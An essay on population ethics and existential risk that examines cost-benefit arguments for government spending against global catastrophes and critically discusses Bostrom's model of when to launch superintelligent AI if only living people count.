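For a decision like this, officials use cost-benefit analysis. They compare a policy's costs and benefits in money, and approve it if the benefits are larger. To include deaths, they need to know what people will pay for safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists then say the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

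They get such figures by asking people, or from what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. These figures apply only to small risks spread over many people, since hardly anyone would agree to die for $7 million. They also depend on how much money people have, so they are lower in poorer countries.

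### What $400 billion would buy

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing them, even if future generations don't matter at all:

1. Over the next century, Ord's estimates imply a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 percent.
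2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent in the next one.
3. A ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion would lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American has at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. With 330 million Americans, the programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
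5. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and we discount it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
7. The benefit is larger than the cost, so the government should pay for the programme.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so even a presentist who ignored the rest of the world should approve of the spending.

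The programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks rivers and sewage for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The itemised costs total about $320 billion, including about $300 billion for biological threats. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in step 1 but gets only $10 billion.

### If the risk is ten times smaller

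The most important number in this argument is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't derive it from the record of any similar programme. The costs would exceed the benefits if the true figure were less than about one in 1,600.

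The 17 percent figure makes the reduction believable, though it doesn't appear in the final multiplication, because a programme that faces a risk of 1.85 percent has to remove only about a nineteenth of it. If the risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to save as many lives. If it still removed only a nineteenth, it would cost $400 billion and produce $65 billion in benefits.

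Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious figures. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, and that $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate are more reasonable. With all three changes, the programme could pass a cost-benefit test even if the risk were ten times smaller.

| Assumptions | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Benefit to Americans | Benefit divided by cost |
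|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious figures | 0.1 | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Cautious figures, Americans alive in 2025 only | 0.1 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Larger cut in risk, otherwise cautious | 0.5 | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| All three changes | 0.5 | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| Cautious figures, risk ten times smaller | 0.01 | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| All three changes, risk ten times smaller | 0.05 | $805 billion | 2 |

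Some of the inputs may be too high or too low. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, some of which, such as a lasting tyranny, might kill far fewer than five billion people. But his figure for AI assumed only a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120. If it arrives much sooner, spreading the risk evenly over ten decades understates the risk in the next decade.

Most of the budget can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual risk of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost. A government that thought extinction very unlikely could still justify buying those measures.

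In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the value of a statistical life to study AI alone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones starts with a 1 percent risk that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 percent of its income on prevention every year until the danger arrives, even if it places no value on future generations.

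If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best amount falls to 8.3 percent of income. If it is 0.1 percent, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8 percent of national income but was zero in about a third of the simulations. Both calculations therefore support large budgets under a wide range of assumptions, but neither shows that prevention is worth funding whenever the risk is above zero.

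### Lewis's early estimate

Gregory Lewis made an earlier, rougher attempt at the same question in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He was answering people who thought that reducing extinction risk mattered only if the total view was true. At the time, 7.6 billion people were alive, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or a total of 247 billion years.

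Lewis assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of it. Each year's spending would then lower the risk by about one in a million and save about 250,000 years of life, at roughly $4,000 each. When he varied the inputs, the cost ranged from $1,500 to $26,000 and averaged $9,200. He concluded that preventing extinction was a good buy compared with much health spending in rich countries, but probably not the best one for someone with a person-affecting view.

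Lewis called the limitations "nigh-innumerable", and most of the uncertainty comes from the two assumptions about risk. One reader assumed a 10 percent risk from AI within 50 years, and that a single payment of $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk. On those figures, the payment would save an expected eight million lives at $125 each. Lewis observed that people whose estimates differ this much mostly disagree about the facts rather than about population ethics.

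His approach also shows why Shulman and Thornley's argument suits a rich government better than a charity. On the cautious figures, their programme would save an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would save an expected 25 million, at $16,000 each. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, use an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that distributing malaria nets saves a life for about $5,000. A donor who cared equally about every living person would buy the nets first. The American programme passes its cost-benefit test because the government is willing to spend millions of dollars to save one American.

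### What voters would refuse to pay

If preventing extinction is worth so much to living people, we might expect the argument from future people to strengthen the case. Shulman and Thornley think it proves too much. Suppose a policy would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If we value 330 million Americans at $7 million each, the policy is worth $2.3 million. If we value Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people at the same rate, it is worth $70 trillion, more than twice what the United States produces in a year. (If later centuries each carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, the figure falls to about $7 billion.)

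A government that acted on such calculations might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and keep it.

They also think it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than their own programme would. The best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and they leave less risk for later measures to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads widely, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone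 would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

This example shows diminishing returns, but a quarter of a percentage point is still two and a half times the risk reduction that their cautious calculation attributes to the entire $400 billion programme. On the total view, that quarter point could be worth an enormous sacrifice. They claim that little would be lost, but they measure the loss in percentages of risk, and a small percentage can account for most of the value if the future is large enough.

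The calculation can still include the concern that people alive today have for future people. Citizens may be willing to pay for things that don't benefit them, such as a wilderness they will never visit. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay. The US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year for that purpose.

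They want people who care about the far future to persuade their fellow citizens to give more, but not to press governments to spend beyond what citizens will support. They have some evidence that persuasion could work. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But people who judge extinction uniquely bad may still be unwilling to pay much tax to prevent it.

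### Ord's objections

Ord raised several objections when Thornley posted an earlier version, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, on an online forum. He supported the general approach but doubted that the figures would secure enough money. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth as much. On those figures, the benefits to Britain would be about a twenty-fifth as large, and even the most favourable estimate in the table would fall to about $320 billion, less than the programme costs.

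Thornley answered that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that if the argument relies on them, it is less plausible that cost-benefit analysis is always enough. Thornley agreed, but the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, gave him some optimism. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the treaty was worth implementing for the United States alone, and would be even more worthwhile if other countries joined.

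Ord also pointed out that a government need not buy the whole package. Suppose half of it costs $200 billion and produces 90 percent of the benefits. On the cautious figures, that half is worth $581 billion. The other half also costs $200 billion but is worth only $65 billion, so the government should not buy it, even though the package as a whole is worth more than it costs. Thornley accepted that this point was important, and replied that each measure would plausibly be worth its cost on less cautious assumptions. He then wrote a new paragraph with a more favourable estimate.

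Ord's other practical worry was that officials distrust speculative numbers, and that voters and politicians find cost-benefit analysis dull or even repellent. Thornley agreed that the estimates needed work. On the second point, he explained that he and Shulman were proposing a limit on what governments should fund, and that campaigners could still use other arguments for that funding, including appeals to future generations.

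They disagreed more deeply about democracy. Ord said that we elect representatives to act on our ideals as well as our interests, and that we admire leaders who saw a moral truth before the public did, as some did over slavery. He thought Shulman and Thornley should say only that very demanding policies are infeasible. Thornley said that arguing for future people is not undemocratic, but he still thought it would be wrong for a government to impose heavy burdens far beyond what its citizens would accept.

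Ord also denied that concern for future generations has to lead to extreme policies. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what we may demand of anyone. He proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, and perhaps eventually to 1 percent of the world's output. Thornley conceded that some arguments from future people are moderate, but said a government can't use them to work out how much safety each billion dollars should buy. Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of providing such a figure, although the figure is only as reliable as the guess about how much the programme would lower the risk.

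### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Those who appeal to future people usually treat extinction as a special case because survivors of any smaller disaster could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden question this. They grant that every good life counts equally, whenever it is lived, but still conclude that preventing extinction may not be the best use of a donor's money.

They compare policymakers who want to save as many current lives as possible with a donor who wants there to be as many lives as possible, present and future. Suppose the policymakers have divided their budget so that another $1 million would help living people equally wherever they spent it. If spending it on preventing extinction would lower that risk by one in a billion, spending it on preventing a war that kills half of humanity must lower the risk of that war by two in a billion, because the war is half as bad for the living.

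The donor now has $1 million to add. If the war would leave every later generation half as large as it would otherwise be, it would also be half as bad as extinction for all lives together, and the two uses of the money are equally good. If the population would soon recover, few future lives would be lost to the war, and preventing extinction is better. Alexandrie therefore stresses that extinction deserves priority in this framework only if the population would at least partly recover from smaller catastrophes.

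Standard economic models don't guarantee that it would. Suppose a disease kills half of humanity but leaves farms and factories standing:

- If social customs determine how many children people have, the survivors go on having families of the usual size, and the population stays half as large as it would have been.
- If natural resources limit the population, as Thomas Malthus believed, the survivors have more land each and can afford more children, so the population recovers.
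- In a model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, higher wages make children easier to afford but also make time away from work more expensive. With standard inputs, Alexandrie and Eden find that disasters which kill more than about 13 percent of people lead to an even larger percentage loss in the long run.

A nuclear war might destroy half of the factories as well as half of the people. Each survivor would then have as much equipment to work with as before, and wages would be unchanged. In the models where natural resources don't limit the population, each survivor would have as many children as without the war, so the population would stay half as large as it would otherwise have been.

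By the same reasoning, saving one life can add people to every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden combine a malaria net programme that saves a life for $5,000 with $40,000 of investment, so that the extra person has as much capital as everyone else. At $45,000 per life, $100 increases a population of eight billion by about one part in 3.6 trillion. If the increase lasts forever and we expect 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, the $100 adds about 275 billion more. This is roughly 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimated for $100 spent on preventing pandemics.

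Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this literally, because it assumes that one model of family size will hold for as long as humanity lasts. Their framework also assumes that policymakers already divide their budgets well among different risks. If governments neglect extinction more than smaller disasters, donating to prevent extinction can achieve more than the framework implies. Preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters are also hard to separate in practice, because a network that detects new pathogens early helps against both mild and severe pandemics.

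The argument is still a useful correction to Parfit's comparison, which depends on the survivors of the 99 percent war being likely to rebuild. It implies that some smaller catastrophes are much worse than the comparison suggests, though extinction is no less bad. Someone who counts all future lives therefore has more reason to prevent those catastrophes too.

### Refuges and distant dangers

If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are roughly correct, a government that counts only the living has reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on prevention. Its priorities would differ somewhat from those of a government that valued future people highly. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, and the chance that such a war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent. The 5 percent risk matters more for people alive now, so a government that counts only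 them would spend a larger share of its budget on preventing nuclear war than one that also valued future people.

A government's willingness to pay has a limit. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, the United States should not fund it alone, though a group of countries might fund it together.

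Distant dangers also count for little. In Bramble's example, an asteroid will destroy the Earth in 200 years unless we stop it. If there are still 330 million Americans then, their lives will be worth $2.3 quadrillion at $7 million each. Discounting that by 7 percent a year, to reflect people's impatience and what the money could earn elsewhere, reduces it to about $3 billion today. Discounting by 3 percent a year reduces it to about $6 trillion. A strict presentist would pay nothing on behalf of the people the asteroid would kill, since none of them is alive yet.

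The difference is clearest with a refuge, a stocked shelter where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Suppose a refuge holds 1,000 people who would otherwise die in any global catastrophe. If the risk of one this decade is 1.85 percent, the refuge saves 18.5 lives in expectation, worth about $130 million. If it cost $10 billion, nearly all of the money would have to come from citizens who wanted humanity to continue after they and almost everyone they knew had died. Americans could pay for it in about six years at $5 a year each. If they cared only about people who exist anyway, they would have no reason to build it at that price.

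## When to launch superintelligent AI if only living people count

Most of the precautions in the last section benefit living people, because a pandemic or a nuclear war would endanger them without bringing any benefit. Superintelligent AI, which would far surpass humans at almost every kind of thinking, might benefit them greatly. If it could cure ageing, everyone who died while its developers were making it safer would miss the cure.

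In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch superintelligent AI if only people who already exist count. The working paper startled many readers because Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future had helped make preventing extinction a moral priority. Compton reportedly refused to accept more than three chances in a million of killing everyone, but on Bostrom's simplest assumptions, launching would raise living people's life expectancy even if that risk were almost 97 percent.

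### A risky operation

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live several more months. She might die on the operating table, but if the surgeon succeeds, she gains many years in better health. A person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but the patient is already in danger, as are people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

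Bostrom compares the options by estimating life expectancy with and without superintelligence. The average person alive today is a little over 30 and people live to about 73, so he gives them another 40 years without it. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

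Let *x* be the probability that launching the AI immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years, while never launching gives them 40. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent.

If the new medicine added only 20 years, people would have 60 years after a successful launch, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the highest worthwhile risk would be 66.7 percent.

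The calculation assumes that a failed launch kills people quickly. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that AI might instead leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year after a successful launch would be good, then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × 1,400 would have to be more than 40 for launching to be worthwhile. The highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97.1 to 48.6 percent. A presentist has to take this possibility seriously, because living people would suffer.

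### How long to wait

Developers could launch now, never launch, or wait while researchers make the AI safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting, one person in 40 dies and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction of its current level.

Suppose the risk of dying in the launch is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. After a year it is 18 percent, so a person's chance of surviving the launch has risen from 80 to 82 percent, an improvement of one part in 40. But one person in 40 has died in the meantime, so waiting has gained roughly nothing. Waiting would help if the risk were higher and do harm if it were lower.

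More exactly, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, which is 0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year. This gives 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent takes eight months to fall that far, and one that starts at 50 percent takes a little over nine years. If the risk is already 5 percent, developers should launch immediately.

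Long waits make sense only when safety improves at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, but only about a year if it falls by 99 percent a year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year or less, launching at once is best, because people's chance of dying during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety.

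Bostrom then makes three cumulative changes to the model. He discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and lets each extra year matter less to someone who already has many.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With 3 percent discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also matter less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
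| 5 percent | 50 percent | 7 months | 7.5 months | Launch now | 4 months |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 percent | None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 80 percent | 1 percent | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3 percent a year, they are worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed today, while the 40 years we expect anyway are worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never is then 1 − 18/33, or roughly 45 percent, compared with 97 percent without discounting. A permanent risk of 50 percent is above the new limit, so the advice changes from launching now to never launching.

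The last column allows for few people being willing to flip a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. It adds only mild caution, though. Leaving discounting aside, someone with the preferences Bostrom uses would give up a certain 40 more years of life for a coin flip between dying immediately and living more than about 102 more years. Bostrom takes this degree of caution from research in health economics, but many people would surely want better odds.

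### Fewer early deaths

The model also makes waiting look worse than it is. If one person in 40 died each year, 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or one person in 129. Bostrom's rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it keeps the risk of death constant over time, whereas most people alive today are too young to be at much risk of dying soon.

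With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, using the real death rate in the formula increases the best wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but it would still be years.

Better medicine could extend the wait further. Bostrom suggests that if we learned that treatments developed without superintelligence would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, most of us could expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to spend those years on safety. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although the case for hurrying depends heavily on there being no other cure.

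Bostrom favours building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system and the initial risk is 20 percent. If they can't build it any faster, they should pause for about nine months before launching. If they could build it immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, which would still bring the launch forward by about 4.5 years.

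He doesn't claim that governments should therefore speed up AI or reject a pause. Nobody fully controls the timing, and trying to control it could have other effects. A badly designed pause might move the work to secret military projects or less careful countries, or require enforcement that makes the world more totalitarian.

### A standard Bostrom does not endorse

Bostrom leaves for future work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. When readers challenged him, he replied that he would neither argue that the person-affecting standard is correct nor endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies before trying to combine the parts.

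Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He expects readers to take Bostrom's paper as an argument for building superintelligence quickly, and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis first. Philosophers often work out what a theory implies without believing it, and the paper's title does mention existing people. But Bostrom also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate analogy. That sentence, quoted alone, makes his conclusion sound much stronger than it is.

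### Whether people would accept the offer

A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating. Häggström, who made the same point about the taxi driver, says that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom answers that the patient makes the final decision, but somebody can still work out the odds for her. Likewise, we can study the consequences of launching without settling who should decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the result.

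Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He doesn't think an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would name even 1 percent. He thinks they would be more likely to find the question crazy. He concedes that someone could call such people confused about their own interests, but he regards overruling them for that reason as a form of paternalism he can't support.

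Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposite prediction. He believes that every living person would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, because we already risk death every day for much smaller pleasures. Neither writer cites a survey to support these predictions. People's acceptance of everyday risks is also poor evidence that they would accept this one, since hardly anybody would drive to work if the trip carried even a 1 percent chance of death.

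Decker goes further and argues that extinction is nothing special, because it only rearranges deaths that were going to happen anyway. But we could say the same of murder. If a launch killed everyone, eight billion people would lose about 40 years each. Decker accepts that some safety is worth having, so the disagreement is over whether extinction is worse than those lost years. Decker thinks it isn't, partly because the non-identity problem leaves no definite group of future people whom we could ask to accept the risk.

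Even among the living, people's interests differ. Suppose that a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old who expects another eight years would gain from any risk below 1 − 8/28, or 71 percent. A 20-year-old who expects another 60 would gain only if the risk were below 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the older person should want to launch and the younger one should not, but any launch would affect them both.

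Bostrom agrees that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He adds that the best launch date is earlier if we give extra weight to those who are worse off, as many people think we should. He rejects the objection that about 70 years is a full life, so that the old have little left to lose and the young have a stronger claim to reach that age safely. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine and a better world could relieve.

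### Children, grandchildren and later generations

Living people also care about what happens to others. In a comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that the model leaves out these wishes.

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives makes little difference overall. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, but they may want an earlier one for her sake. This seems a reasonable guess about living relatives, but it doesn't apply to descendants not yet born, because they have no grandparents whose lives an earlier launch could save. Bostrom accepts that many people don't want the world to end, but leaves that for a separate analysis of extinction risk.

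A presentist can still give weight to whether later generations exist. Scheffler argued that our own lives would lose much of their point if nobody came after us, and living people would bear that loss. Living people may also be willing to give something up for the sake of later generations, as Shulman and Thornley suggested when they proposed asking citizens what they would pay.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people would wait to launch if they were willing to give up part of their own life expectancy for all future generations. In the basic model, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People who count only their own lives should wait eight months, and can then expect to live about 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they would wait 11 years and could still expect to live 1,008 years, and the risk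 at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 18.6 percent. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

So even a modest concern for the future can outweigh much of the case for hurrying, partly because living people gain very little from launching at exactly the right moment. In this example, waiting eight months instead of launching immediately adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

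Readers disagreed about whether people care even that much. One noted that birth rates are falling worldwide and that governments have been slow to give up cheap fossil fuels to protect the climate. Another replied that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone went on to live happily. Both may be right, because people can think extinction terrible and still be reluctant to sacrifice much to prevent it. But sacrificing 112 years out of 1,120 would still leave them with far more than anyone has now.

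Another objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned in the same way. Alchemists in 1400 could, hypothetically, have found an elixir that was equally likely to give everyone alive another 1,400 years or kill them all. If only the people then alive counted, they should have drunk it, since they would have lived another 700 years on average. Most of us think that would have been a terrible thing to do, and not only because we might never have been born. A presentist can object that not everyone would have agreed to drink it, but would have no objection if everyone had.

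### Long life for 3 percent of people

Because the model adds up expected years of life, it gives the same result for a 97 percent risk that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the fraction of people a launch would kill. One reader imagined an offer to kill 97 percent of people now and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, which is more than 40. The reader thought almost everyone would find the offer abhorrent.

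Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models give less weight to extra years for people who already have many. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that some people object to the lottery's unequal results even when everyone had the same chance.

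These replies explain why we would condemn the lottery, but they don't make the joint gamble look much better. A company that knowingly took a 97 percent risk of killing everyone would hardly be innocent because it hadn't picked its victims. The reader also pointed out that the gamble is worse in one respect, since the lottery leaves 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while the gamble will probably leave nobody. Parfit saw the same difference between his two nuclear wars, but someone who counts only living people's years of life can't give it any weight.

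### The cost of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die each day, so delaying the launch by a year would lose about 62 million lives, assuming that a successful AI would have saved everyone who died. Extinction would kill eight billion people. If only living people count, a year's delay must therefore lower the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points (62 million divided by eight billion) to save as many lives as it loses.

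If we count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, the same delay must lower the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, or one in eight million, to break even. That figure assumes humanity would be safe after the launch. The table also allows for later risks, using the five billion people per century that Sagan's estimate implies.

| Whom we count | Expected number of people | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
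|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 8 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| Future people too, with a 20 percent risk in every later century | 28 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| Future people too, with a 0.1 percent risk in every later century | 5 trillion | 0.001 percentage points |
| Future people too, with no later risk | 500 trillion | 0.00001 percentage points |

The calculation also ignores the fact that some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. If the risk is 20 percent, accounting for this lowers the first figure from 0.8 to about 0.6. The calculation treats every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if a successful launch would give everyone about the same very long life. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the people who died waiting would each lose 20 years, while victims of a catastrophe would lose 60, and the first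 figure would fall to about 0.3. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the chance of a war or pandemic during the delay that superintelligence could have prevented, and any suffering it could have relieved.

Bostrom (2003) made a similar comparison in *Astronomical Waste*. He begins with an argument for haste. If our descendants could settle the nearby galaxies, then even on a cautious estimate, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and we can realistically change the date by only years or decades, so losing the whole future would be far worse than starting a little late. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so on the total view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

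If only the living count, a percentage point is worth 80 million lives, which is what a delay of about 1.3 years would cost.

Bostrom already noted this difference in 2003. He wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive would die of old age before the benefits arrived, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. The later paper analyzes this tradeoff in detail.

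Suppose the risk of extinction from launching now is 10 percent, and ten years of research would halve it. Waiting would save an expected 400 million living people from catastrophe, but about 620 million would die in the meantime. If a successful launch would give everyone another 1,400 years, a presentist should launch now. Counting future people favors waiting, even if we expect humanity to face a 20 percent risk in every later century. In that case, 28 billion people would be at stake, and halving the risk would save an expected 1.4 billion of them. Using Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion people, it would save an expected 25 trillion.

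Whether living people should wait depends on how much they stand to gain from superintelligence. If it would add only 20 years to their lives, the ten-year wait would lose them 12.4 billion years of life but save 24 billion. Waiting would then be in their own interest, and counting future people would strengthen the case for it.

Häggström previously called arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, because a 10 percent risk of killing everyone alive was reason enough to stop. That risk is reason enough if living people can expect only modest benefits from a launch. If they can expect more than a thousand extra years of life each, he needs an argument besides the number of deaths to oppose it. In his reply to Bostrom, he appeals to consent, to what people actually want, and to his own concern for future generations.
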